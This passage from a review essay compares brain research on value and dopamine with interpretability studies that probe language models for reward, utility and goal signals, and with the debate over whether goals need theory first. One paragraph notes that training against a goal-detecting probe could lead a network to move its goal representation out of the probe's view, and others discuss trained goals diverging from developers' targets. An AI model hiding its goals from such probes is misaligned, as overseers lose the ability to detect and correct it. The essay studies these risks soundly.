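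The fitted Q-learner gave a prediction error for every choice. Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the 80 layers. The training data included games in which the rewards or routes changed halfway through, since sudden changes produce large errors. They then correlated every feature with the errors. A feature in layer 34 had the highest correlation, r = 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Its activation jumped when Llama reached an unexpected state or received an unexpected reward. The correlation is probably somewhat inflated because it is the highest found across all the layers.

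Setting this feature to zero before each choice made Llama earn less and choose less like a Q-learner. Forcing it to −10 weakened later activity's correlations with both Q-values and prediction errors. As a control, the researchers switched off the feature least correlated with prediction error in the same layer, and Llama's choices fitted the Q-learner as well as before.

That control may have been too easy to pass. The feature with the lowest correlation could be rarely active, and removing a feature that is nearly always zero changes almost nothing. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) more strictly compares removing each feature of interest with removing random features whose activations are about as large at the same positions in the text. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, removing features tied to single tokens did more damage than removing their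 matched controls, even among the quarter of features with the weakest activations. The same comparison for the Llama feature would show whether the damage came from the information it carried or only from the size of its activations.

In another task, instead of playing, Llama predicted the moves of fifty Q-learning programs that were learning to cross a grid of 25 squares. It predicted them better when its prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones, so it was using the rewards. Four features, all from layer 40 or later, correlated with the programs' prediction errors at 0.75 or above. Switching them off made Llama's predictions clearly worse, while switching off four weakly correlated features from the same layers had little effect.

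This experiment avoids one weakness of the first, because the researchers programmed the learners and knew their true prediction errors instead of estimating them. But a feature that tracks the learners' errors may be part of a description of those learners, and it would not show that Llama was learning to get reward for itself.

In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk among 15 named points arranged in three clusters and predicted the next point. A variant of temporal-difference learning can learn such a map from errors in predicting places instead of reward. Llama's predictions were nearly perfect after about 100 steps, and some of its features correlated strongly with this variant's errors. In Costa and colleagues' experiments, dopamine also followed errors in predicting neutral cues. Both matches with the theory are evidence about how a system learns but not about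 what it is trying to get.

### Units named after value and dopamine neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, chose the reward themselves, whereas Demircan and colleagues fitted a learner to the model's behaviour. A correct answer to a maths problem earned 1 and a wrong one 0, so the value of a partial answer was the probability that the model would finish it correctly.

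To find this value in the activations, they trained a probe, a two-layer network that reads one layer of the model at each token and outputs a prediction. The temporal-difference rule trained each prediction to match the next one, and the last to match the reward. Suppose the probe predicts 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 over an answer that turns out to be correct, which earns a reward of 1. If we ignore the tiny discount, the errors are 0, 0.3 and 0.2. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the sum of their squares, which here is 0.13.

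They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with the units that had the smallest weights, until fewer than 1% were left. The probe still predicted about as well as before, so they named the surviving units *value neurons*. They measured accuracy as the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a problem the model will solve than to one it won't, so guessing gives 0.5. Before the model had written anything, the probe averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. Ranking the questions by length alone averaged 0.62, and in the smallest model, length predicted better than the probe. The probe's predictions before an answer starts may therefore partly reflect how long or hard the question looks. At the end of an answer, its accuracy was mostly above 0.8.

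To look for prediction errors, Xu and colleagues split each answer into paragraphs. They had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each paragraph, and used the share of correct endings as the value at that point. If two of ten endings are correct before a paragraph and seven of ten after it, the paragraph has a prediction error of +0.5. They trained another probe on the paragraphs where the value changed by more than 0.3, and called the few units it relied on most *dopamine neurons*. In the examples they plotted, the activation of one unit in layer 5 rose when the model reached a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

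Those examples look more convincing than the averages. In one model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 across layers, even at the best of the four cut-offs the researchers tried. The signal is still useful. When three models each wrote four versions of every paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest, their accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they kept a version at random.

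Xu and colleagues took a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning and switched off the top 1% of value units in one layer by setting them to zero. They compared this with switching off the same proportion of units chosen in other ways. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems that the model still solved. The intact model solved 75.2%.

| Units set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
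|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value units | 37.0 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 1.2 | 20.3 |
| Random units | 77.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 74.6 |
| Units from a probe trained to predict the next token | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 76.4 |
| Units with the largest weights | 74.6 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| Units chosen by Wanda, a method for shrinking networks | 74.8 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 73.4 | 65.8 |

Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and name two problems. A probe trained on a different set of answers might select different units. The value units also overlap with units that have unusually large activations, and switching those off can disrupt a model whatever they represent. A random 1% of units is a poor control for this because it mostly misses the large ones. In layer 2, the researchers added four controls based on known kinds of extreme units and weights. The most damaging control lowered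 accuracy to 65.8%, compared with 37.0% for the value units. This makes activation size a less likely explanation in layer 2, but they did not run these controls in the layers where the damage was greatest. They also credit Nell Watson, who ran an independent pre-registered replication, with improving their understanding of the results.

Even if size does not explain the drop in accuracy, the drop is hard to interpret. A student can solve an equation without estimating the chance of getting it right, so removing only such an estimate should not reduce a model's accuracy to 1.2%. The units probably carry something the model needs to do the mathematics itself.

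Xu and colleagues offer a test of whether the units are specific to reward. Switching off value units in layer 2 lowered scores on three sets of reasoning problems by 16 to 40 percentage points, but changed scores on two sets of factual questions by only +3.6 and −3.0 points. A correct factual answer is also a success, however, so switching off units that tracked the chance of success should affect both kinds of question or neither. Long calculations may simply be easier to disrupt, because each step depends on the ones before it. Similarly, disabling certain transistors in Jonas and Kording's study stopped some games and not others, though the transistors were not specific to those games.

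Xu and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B before its reinforcement learning and on two models that other researchers had made from it using different methods. Among the top 1% of units in each model, the original shared roughly 44% with each descendant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. So most of these signals were not created by training on mathematical rewards, but were already present in a model that had learned mainly from text.

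The researchers defined reward as a correct answer, without using any choices made by the model. If they had rewarded short answers, the same procedure would have found units that predict brevity. The value units are therefore evidence that the model has information about whether it will answer correctly, which is closer to confidence than to a preference. Xu and colleagues say that the names "value" and "dopamine" describe similar computational roles and do not establish a biological correspondence.

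### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Like the juice experiments, the "utility engineering" line of work on language models, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues started in 2025, begins with choices. They present a model with two options at a time, record which it picks, and fit a utility to every option. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues used this method in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) to look for the utilities inside Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B.

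Each option was a task, such as a maths problem, a piece of code or a request for fiction. The model read two tasks and completed whichever it chose. In its simplest form, the equation that links choices to utilities is

P(choose task 1) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / s),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two utilities, s is the amount of noise in the choices, and Φ is the S-shaped function from the juice task. If one task's utility is higher by s, the model should pick it 84% of the time. If it is higher by 2s, the model should pick it about 98% of the time. There are no gambles in this design, so the sizes of the gaps between utilities come from how consistently the model chooses. They depend on the assumption that the noise has this shape.

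Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities for 6,000 tasks. They then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from a weighted sum of the activations at the end of the task's description. They tested the probe on tasks left out of training, using utilities fitted to a separate run of choices. The predicted and fitted utilities had a correlation of 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. When they left a whole topic out of training and tested the probe on it, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872.

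A probe could predict a model's choices without reading any preference. If the model likes mathematics and dislikes abusive requests, a probe only has to recognize the topic to predict its choices well. Separating value from the kind of juice poses the same difficulty. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a *text encoder*, a separate model that turns text into numbers representing its content and that took no part in the choices. This probe predicted utilities less well than the probes on the two models' activations, and it fell further behind on topics it had not seen. They accept that the encoder is not a purely descriptive control, because they trained its probe on the same utilities and the probe may have picked up some evaluation too.

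It is better to change the preference and keep the task the same, as Critchley and Rolls did when they let a monkey drink its fill of a juice. Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt. On tasks about the subject of the added sentence, changes in the probe's predictions correlated with changes in the model's choices at about 0.95. They also gave the models a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence that described an interest. Out of 50 tasks, the one matching that interest showed the largest change in the probe's score in 36 of 40 comparisons in Gemma and 26 of 28 in Qwen.

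The hardest version used a prompt that told the model to play an "evil" persona. The researchers took 500 harmful requests, wrote a harmless version of each on the same topic, and supplied an answer that carried out each request. They then read the probe at the end of the answer. Without a persona, the probe in Gemma scored the harmful answers 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones, but under the evil persona it scored them 1.15 points higher. The text encoder's probe scored the harmful answers lower in both cases, by 3.23 points without the persona and by 1.01 points with the persona in the text. So the change of sign in Gemma seems to reflect the persona's preference more than the words in the conversation.

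This reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the answer. In Qwen, and in both models at the end of the request, the gap shrank without changing sign. The probe's predictions for whole sets of tasks were also much weaker under the persona. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the default persona's and +0.243 with the predictions of the probe trained on the default persona. The second correlation is in the right direction but accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

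To test whether the signal affects choice, Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task's description and subtracting it from those for the other. The probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 0.01 with the strongest push against it to about 0.99 with the strongest push towards it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The largest push was 6% of the typical size of the activations in that layer. They chose the layer using a separate set of 50 pairs, but chose the range of strengths after seeing the main results, with a check that the model's text still made sense, so the exact endpoints matter less than the steep rise between them. By comparison, Ballesta and colleagues obtained only modest biases by stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex.

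Steering had no comparable effect in Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. In Gemma, steering worked best at layer 23, but the probe generalized best to new situations at layer 32. The layer where a signal is easiest to read can therefore differ from the layer where changing it has the most effect.

It is also uncertain what the direction represents. It separated true statements from false ones in both models, though the probe was never trained on truth labels. Yi-Long Lu and colleagues (2025), whose work Gilg and colleagues discuss, found a single axis in another Qwen model that controlled judgments of value, sentiment and truth. The direction in Gemma may likewise be a general approval signal, with preference between tasks as one use of it.

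The direction is less likely to be a signal to obey the persona. When the researchers pushed the evil persona towards a harmless task, it chose that task, against its instructions. They concede that this doesn't exclude every explanation. The direction might still make one task more prominent to the model, as a rewarding picture attracts a monkey's attention. They also found several directions, at right angles to one another, that predicted the same preferences, so they claim only to have found one such representation.

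Language models can contain many kinds of evaluative signals. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) reported 171 directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, and showed that these directions affect the text it produces. Gilg and colleagues instead derived their signal from choices, which makes it the closest parallel to offer value in the juice experiments. The parallel is limited because a paragraph of instructions changed the model's utilities, whereas the monkeys already had their own tastes for juice. Gilg and colleagues attribute the utilities to the persona, not to the model as a whole.

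### Controls that cut one result from 95% to 65%

The accuracy of a probe depends heavily on how researchers test it. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tested whether a small model's activations reveal which of two replies human raters had preferred. The model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, runs its layers four times for each token. It made no choices itself.

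In the first version of the paper, a small trained network, the evaluator, picked the preferred reply 95.2% of the time, and a linear probe did so 84.5% of the time. In the third version, these figures are 64.7% and 61.5%. Three controls account for most of the drop.

The largest problem was that the preferred reply always came first during testing. The evaluator scored pairs of replies, and a positive score meant the first was better. It had learned to favour the first position by an average of 1.26 points, which was larger than its typical response to the content. Suppose it wrongly prefers the rejected reply by 0.5 based on content alone. With the preferred reply first, the score is −0.5 + 1.26 = +0.76, and the test counts this as a success. With the order reversed, the score is 0.5 + 1.26 = 1.76, so the evaluator picks the rejected reply. Averaging its preference for the same reply over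 both orders removes the 1.26 and shows that it prefers the rejected reply.

Kirin reran the original test and got 94.9% accuracy with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. In about three quarters of the pairs, the evaluator chose whichever reply came first. The original paper had checked for order effects by swapping 100 pairs, and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change a correlation, so the check could not detect the bias. The first version had also attributed the peak in accuracy after the second round of training, and the collapse that followed, to the training schedule. When both orders were averaged, accuracy never peaked, because the earlier pattern came from a bias towards the first reply that had grown and then disappeared.

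The linear probe was first tested on examples derived from the same pairs of replies it had been trained on, a problem Kirin compares to setting an exam from the homework. Keeping each pair entirely in either the training set or the test set removed the overlap.

The remaining control instead raised the probe's accuracy. The second version had cut off the end of long conversations, which was the only part where the two replies differed. This made 7.7% of the test pairs identical, and counting them as errors lowered the probe's accuracy by four to five points. Keeping the end of each conversation corrected this.

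The remaining signal is weak but probably real, since always picking the longer reply was right only 51.8% of the time. Gilg and colleagues had taken the first two precautions by randomizing the order of the tasks and testing on separate tasks. Kirin's correction also matters because it withdrew a claim about how the model represents preference.

The first version had concluded that the model stores preference as a comparison between two replies and not as a property of each. Hayden and Niv argue for something similar in the brain. The evidence was that a probe trained on the difference between two sets of activations did far better than one trained on single replies. But for a linear probe with weights w, and activations h₁ and h₂ for the two replies,

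w · (h₁ − h₂) = w · h₁ − w · h₂.

If a linear probe gives 5 for one reply and 3 for the other, it gives 2 for their difference. Scoring the comparison is therefore the same as scoring each reply and subtracting, so no linear probe can show which of the two the model does. Once Kirin gave both probes the same data, they differed by less than two points.

Nonlinear networks can test the question. A network that read both replies together was right 65.6% of the time, and one that scored each reply separately was right 64.9% of the time. The gap was 0.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.0 to 1.4). This result leaves the question open under a rule that Kirin set before fitting the networks.

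### Goals and plans in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cross grids with walls to reach a goal square. The prompt contained the whole map as text and the model's instructions, so the goal was known from the start. The researchers asked how well the model pursued the goal and whether they could find the goal in its activations.

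The model made the best possible move 97.3% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 78.7% of the time on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. Adding a key did, even though there was no door to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves went towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from text about games that keys help players progress. A utility function fitted to these routes would give the key some value, although the key had no value under the instructions.

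To recover how the model represented the map, they trained a probe to classify each square as agent, goal, wall or empty. A nonlinear probe was right for about 70% of squares. On grids 11 squares wide, it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe found most goal squares but also labelled some of their neighbours as goals. Its best single guess at the goal's location was on average less than two steps from the true goal. A search that used only linear probes, as Gilg and colleagues' did, would have missed most of this information.

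A model with an imprecise map might choose a move that is wrong on the real grid but right on its map. To test this, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, which they take as evidence that many failures came from a poor map and not from lack of a goal.

At every grid size, however, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one. If the model acted on the decoded map, the reverse should be true. The researchers attribute this to their method, which reduced a blurred goal to a single square. When they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than the real grid. But allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct, so the fit would have improved somewhat in any case.

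They also tried to decode the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder had to output all ten at once so that it couldn't use its early guesses to predict later moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from activations recorded before the model reasoned in text and 66.5% from those recorded after, where random guessing would give 25%. But the activations from before reasoning were better for predicting the first five moves together, with all five correct 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning seems to sharpen the model's representation of its next move and weaken that of its longer plan. The probe's accuracy on the map also fell after reasoning, from 75% to 60%.

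Guessing is a low standard, since a path through a grid often continues in a straight line and rarely turns back on itself. A decoder that had learned only these patterns would do better than guessing. Bigger decoders did not do consistently better, which is some evidence that the decoders weren't solving the maze themselves.

Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens for the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. Replacing every layer at the grid's tokens is close to giving the model a different map, so that result doesn't show where the goal is inside the network.

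*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a similar gap for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Its probes could detect them, but steering the activations corrected none of them in any of seven models, with six steering strengths and two choices of layer.

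## Whether finding goals requires a theory first, and where brains and networks differ

Most of the searches in language models began with a quantity that a theory had already defined, such as a prediction error or a utility. According to the theory-first claim, researchers had to start this way, because without a formal account of goals they would not know what to look for inside a network or how to recognize it. Several people in AI safety hold this view or a similar one.

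### Arguments for starting with theory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, works on the dangers of very capable AI. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) describes MIRI's main aim as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. He suspects that today's concepts of "optimization" and of "aiming" an AI at a task are too vague for the precision a powerful system would require. For example, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue reasons only about a chessboard, so nobody worries that it will take over the world. A more dangerous system would presumably reason about the real world, but Soares can't say exactly what that means. A hunter-gatherer who thinks the forest is full of spirits is still reasoning about the real world, so accuracy can't be the test.

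Developers could build such a system without resolving the confusion. As Soares points out, evolution produced human brains with no model of what it was doing, and people pursue video games and ice cream, and use birth control, instead of simply spreading their genes. Training could likewise give a network goals that differ from the target its developers chose.

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth uses Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it, to argue for theory. In his example, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got nails like lumps of steel. Wentworth thinks some definitions, which he calls "True Names", do survive this pressure. His example comes from secure electronics, where an engineer wants to stop a device from leaking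 a secret signal.

Suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1, equally often, and the device leaks its square. The correlation between the secret and the leak is zero, because −1 and 1 produce the same leak. But an eavesdropper who sees a 0 knows the secret is 0, and one who sees a 1 can rule out 0. *Mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, is about 0.92 bits here. An engineer who checks only for zero correlation would miss this leak, whereas zero mutual information would guarantee that the eavesdropper learns nothing about the secret. Wentworth argues that equally robust definitions of "optimizer" and "goal" would let researchers inspect a trained system directly for goals that its developers didn't intend.

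The researchers who trained probes on the maze-solving networks described earlier have a similar plan. They hope to list the properties every objective must have, to rule out parts of a network, and the properties only objectives have, to identify one. Their position is milder than MIRI's because they treat their definition as provisional and revise it through experiments. According to the Alignment Forum's page on *Agent foundations*, the name for this kind of theoretical work, some people consider it necessary for AI alignment and others prefer more prosaic approaches.

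Wentworth also comes closest to an argument that covers both brains and networks. *What I Was Thinking About Before Alignment* reproduces his 2017 essay, which groups organisms, economies, brains and neural networks as "adaptive systems" shaped by optimization. In each case, he wrote, scientists have plenty of data on the parts but can't work out the system's internal model of the world. He concluded that this was "fundamentally a theory problem", because Google had enormous amounts of data and computing power and still couldn't decode its own networks.

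Other writers on AI safety have used neuroeconomics for a different purpose. *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* suggests that people violate the utility axioms because three valuation systems in the brain conflict, and that people might, on reflection, reject two of them. The third might then resemble a utility function that an AI could serve. A reader asked for evidence for the post's claim that the three-system account was part of the leading theory of human choice. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites neuroeconomics as evidence that human values are complex and hard to specify.

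None of these writers argues that the search for value in the brain shows how to find goals in a network. Anyone making that argument has to combine their views with the history of neuroscience, roughly as follows. Neuroscientists had equations for value and prediction error, then found signals that matched, and could not have found them without the equations. Networks resemble brains in the relevant ways, so researchers will need equations for goals before they can find goals in networks.

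The success of the brain research cannot establish the middle step, because other methods might also have worked. "Need" is also ambiguous. Researchers might need a theory to notice a goal-related signal at all, or only to distinguish it from similar signals. The theory they need might be one of ideal agents, or just a working hypothesis that they are prepared to correct.

### Noticing a signal

Brain research shows that researchers can notice a signal without a formal theory. Olds and Milner found self-stimulation partly by accident, Critchley and Rolls saw neural responses to an odour fade as a monkey drank until it was full, and Schultz's group saw dopamine responses move from the juice to the cue before anyone supplied an equation to describe the shift.

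Soares's own example from physics also counts against the view that theory must come first. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following intuitions that he could express only in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later put them into a few lines of mathematics. Soares concludes that formalization let other researchers share the ideas and build on them quickly. If he is right, formal theory speeds up a field after the first discoveries.

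Wentworth similarly concedes that competition and reputation gave buyers good nails long before economists had robust models of either. People could also see that a one-time pad, a cipher whose random key is as long as the message and never reused, was secure before anyone proved it. But he adds that people repeatedly got markets and encryption wrong, often disastrously, because without a theory it is hard to tell which parts of a method matter. A badly aligned AI might look fine at first, so he doesn't want to rely on luck. The danger of such mistakes is a good reason to want a theory, but it doesn't show that people can't make the discovery without one.

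Researchers studying networks have also noticed unexpected goals without having a formal account of them. In the grid experiment, Arghal and colleagues compared the language model's routes with and without a key that opened nothing, and saw that the model kept collecting it. But an investigator does need some idea of what to vary and what to count, as the purring cats showed.

### Telling value from its look-alikes

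A theory matters more when two signals look alike. The value of an action and the probability of choosing it both rise as an animal learns which action is rewarded. An experimenter can't design a test to separate them without first defining each one. Similarly, the axioms for prediction errors let Rutledge and colleagues rule out the anterior insula as a region that encodes them, and the monkeys' utility curves predicted a pattern of dopamine responses that would not have appeared if the neurons had responded only to reward volume.

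However, the same learning theory also led researchers to mistake neurons with drifting activity for action-value neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein showed this with statistics and simulations. Salience, which is also often mistaken for value, is a concept from psychology. A formal theory is therefore needed to separate quantities that only a formal definition distinguishes, but ordinary controls can deal with drift, movement or the order of options.

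Current theory is far from distinguishing a goal in a network from variables that resemble it, as the maze networks show. The probes found the cheese's position, but a network that seeks cheese must also use the positions of the walls and the mouse. All three positions affect which way the mouse goes, so defining an objective as the criterion for selecting actions doesn't show which one belongs to the goal.

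An intervention could separate a network's goals from its beliefs if researchers knew what to change. In a network that navigates a maze, editing the representation of a wall should change the route but not the destination. Editing the represented location of the cheese should change the destination, but only because the network now has a false belief about where the cheese is. To change the goal itself, researchers would have to make the network go to a gem instead of the cheese while it still represented both objects correctly. Designing this test requires a distinction between what a system believes and what it is trying to reach, but not a complete theory of agency.

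The same researchers also had to correct their description of what a probe measures. They had treated a probe's accuracy as a stand-in for mutual information between a layer and the location of the cheese. But a layer computes its activations from the image, so it can never contain more information about the cheese than the image does. If h is a layer's activations and X is the location, then

I(X; h) ≤ I(X; image),

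where I is mutual information. A high score in a late layer shows that the network has kept the information in a form that a simple probe can read. This is still useful evidence, though weaker than a claim about how much information the layer holds. The researchers accepted the correction after a reader pointed it out, and the precise definition of mutual information made the error easy to see.

### Ideal agents and working hypotheses

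Expected-utility theory describes someone who chooses with perfect consistency, and Allais's gambles show that people often don't choose that way. Beren Millidge goes further in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), arguing that people lack the wiring to be true utility maximizers and that a utility function explains none of the features of human values that a good theory should cover.

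The theory was still useful to neuroscientists as a working hypothesis, and they didn't have to show that it was the correct theory of agents before recording from neurons. An experimenter can measure a monkey's utility for juice as long as its choices are orderly over the gambles in the experiment, even if it violates the axioms elsewhere. Similarly, researchers have revised temporal-difference learning several times and kept using it throughout.

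A theory of ideal agents can also be too permissive. With three goods there are three pairs to choose from, and so 2³ = 8 possible sets of choices. Six of these fit a ranking and two form a cycle, so an animal that chose at random would fit a ranking 75% of the time. With five goods there are ten pairs and 1,024 possible sets of choices, of which only 120 fit a ranking. An animal that chose at random would then fit one only about 12% of the time, so a fit is better evidence that its choices aren't random.

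This only holds if the analyst fixes the list of goods in advance. If "A when the alternative is B" counts as a different good from "A when the alternative is C", then any set of choices maximizes some utility function, because the analyst can assign 1 to whatever the animal took from each pair and 0 to what it left. In the juice experiments, the goods were amounts of juice, and the experimenters set them. Anyone who applies the theory to a network has to decide what the outcomes are, and the theory doesn't help with that.

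MIRI researchers want a better theory of agents than this one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that traditional models treat an agent as if it were outside its environment and could model that environment in every detail. A real agent is smaller than the world it has to model. It must reason about itself as a physical system, and its parts can change or work against each other. A monkey faces these problems too, but the juice task avoided them because the monkey chose between two small drinks, and its choice had almost no effect on the world or on itself. A better theory may matter more for an AI system that can alter itself or influence its own training.

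The precision researchers need also depends on how they use the measurement. A monkey's neurons don't change to improve the fit of a physiologist's regression. But if developers penalize a network during training whenever a probe detects an unwanted goal, training favours any change that lowers the probe's reading, including one that moves the goal's representation to a place the probe doesn't read. A rough definition can be good enough for observing a system and still fail when developers optimize against it, which is Wentworth's point about nails. The brain research can't show how good a definition has to be for that second use, because its experiments didn't train monkeys to lower an electrode's reading.

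### Whether the goal is in the system at all

The theory-first claim assumes that a system has a goal for the theory to define. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. In this view, a measurement shows how well a formal model fits a system, so it depends partly on the model the observer chose.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues define a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it maximizes that function. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good for getting it, so every mouse scores zero, including one that is searching hard. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to predict what the other will do,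 and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how specific a goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply to stop being hungry. Training doesn't settle this when certain features always occur together. If every target is yellow, edible and wedge-shaped, the mouse might be seeking any one, two or all three of these features, and all seven possibilities predict the same behaviour in training. An experimenter can separate them with new objects, such as a yellow toy, but the number of possibilities roughly doubles with each extra feature, and ten features allow 1,023.

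A probe may not find a system's goal, since a mouse that seeks something yellow can eat cheese without representing it as cheese. Different systems might also pursue the same goal through different mechanisms. To test this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly.

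Their experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. Sorting points into two groups is a goal only in a loose sense, and the classifier took raw weights as input, whereas most probes use activations. Networks with very different weights can also behave identically. For example, reordering the ten units of a hidden layer along with their connections does not change what the network does, and ten units have about 3.6 million orderings. A classifier that fails because of such differences shows that raw weights are hard to read, but the network may still have a goal that other methods could find.

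In 2024 Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues reported that mice represent how far they have progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. If networks work this way, a search for a stored goal could fail even in a network that reliably pursues a goal.

The juice experiments are compatible with much of this criticism. They don't settle whether a monkey wants juice, sweetness or relief from thirst, and the zero and unit of its utility scale are arbitrary. But the experimenters' models made predictions that could have failed, such as the direction in which stimulating the OFC would bias choices. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions. They propose watching how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations, although they admit that the simulations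 may become outdated as people use AI in new ways. Their argument is stronger against the hope of finding one correct definition of a goal than against using several models and checking their predictions.

### Pointing to a value function

The opposite objection is that some systems have a value function in a known place. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes describes agents whose programmers write separate components for a world model, a value function and a planner. The programmers may be unable to interpret what the value function has learned, but they know where it is in the computer's memory. He contrasts these with agents that learn a policy directly, in which planning may or may not emerge during training and nobody knows in advance where it would be.

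For agents of the first type, locating the value function doesn't require a theory of goals, but it does depend on learning theory, which the programmers used to design the function. Finding the value function isn't enough to know what the agent values, because its inputs come from a learned model of the world whose concepts nobody has labelled.

Byrnes also stresses that such an agent doesn't plan to maximize its reward. Suppose it assigns a plan a value of 10, and carrying out the plan brings a reward of −5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value drops to 10 + 0.1 × (−5 − 10) = 8.5. The agent will keep choosing the plan until enough bad outcomes have lowered the value. If it never tries the plan, the reward never corrects the value. The reward function in the program is therefore an unreliable guide to what the agent will pursue.

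*Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes that much of human preference comes from a critic, the component that estimates future reward, and that an AI with such a critic would let people read and edit its goals easily. A commenter objected that heroin would excite a person's reward system, yet most people don't prefer it. On this view, the preference for avoiding heroin is in the actor, the component that chooses actions, which has learned from the person's whole history. The post's defence is that a person who thinks about addiction beforehand uses the critic to judge that outcome as very bad. Both explanations could be right about different decisions, but then even a clearly labelled critic would contain only some of a system's preferences.

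### Where the teaching signal comes from

Brains and networks also differ in where the learning signal is, which affects how easily anyone can find goals in them. Physiologists can record this signal in an animal's brain while the animal learns. In a typical neural network, a separate training program calculates the reward or error and uses it to adjust the weights, so a search for something like dopamine inside the finished network may find nothing even if the network has goals. The features in Llama that followed prediction errors are an exception, because Llama was learning from its prompt.

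Developers have an advantage because they can read the reward function in their own code, while nobody wrote one for an animal. A video game awards points to a learning program, but an animal only has sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out for itself how good they are. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) call this the reward paradox.

Their solution is that animals represent desired states, or *setpoints*, and experience reward when they get closer to one. If d is the distance between the animal's current state and its desired state, then

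reward = d(before) − d(after).

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of water and 1 unit short of food, and its distance from its goal is the straight-line distance, √(4² + 1²) = 4.12. A drink that supplies one unit of water reduces the distance to √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, so the reward is 0.96. If the animal is instead 1 unit short of water and 4 units short of food, the same drink reduces the distance from 4.12 to 4, so the reward is only 0.12.

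In the usual experiments, reward appears to depend only on the amount of juice, because researchers give thirsty monkeys nothing but liquid and end the session when the monkeys are no longer thirsty enough to work. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that animals may keep their needs on separate scales and act on the greatest need, instead of converting everything to a common currency. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and earned money according to whichever they had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned 2 units. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed how much each choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the lions and elephants were ultimately worth money.

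Setpoints are a reason not to rely on a single theory of what a goal looks like in a network. A system that keeps a room at 20 degrees prefers heating when the room is cold and cooling when it is hot. An investigator who fitted one fixed utility to heating and another to cooling might find them equal on average and wrongly conclude that the system had no preference.

### What the system might want

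The experimenters already knew that thirsty monkeys want juice, but nobody has a list of the goals a network might have. Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to 6,000 tasks, which let them rank only the tasks they had thought to include. If a network had a goal that appeared in none of those tasks, the fitted utilities would not reveal it.

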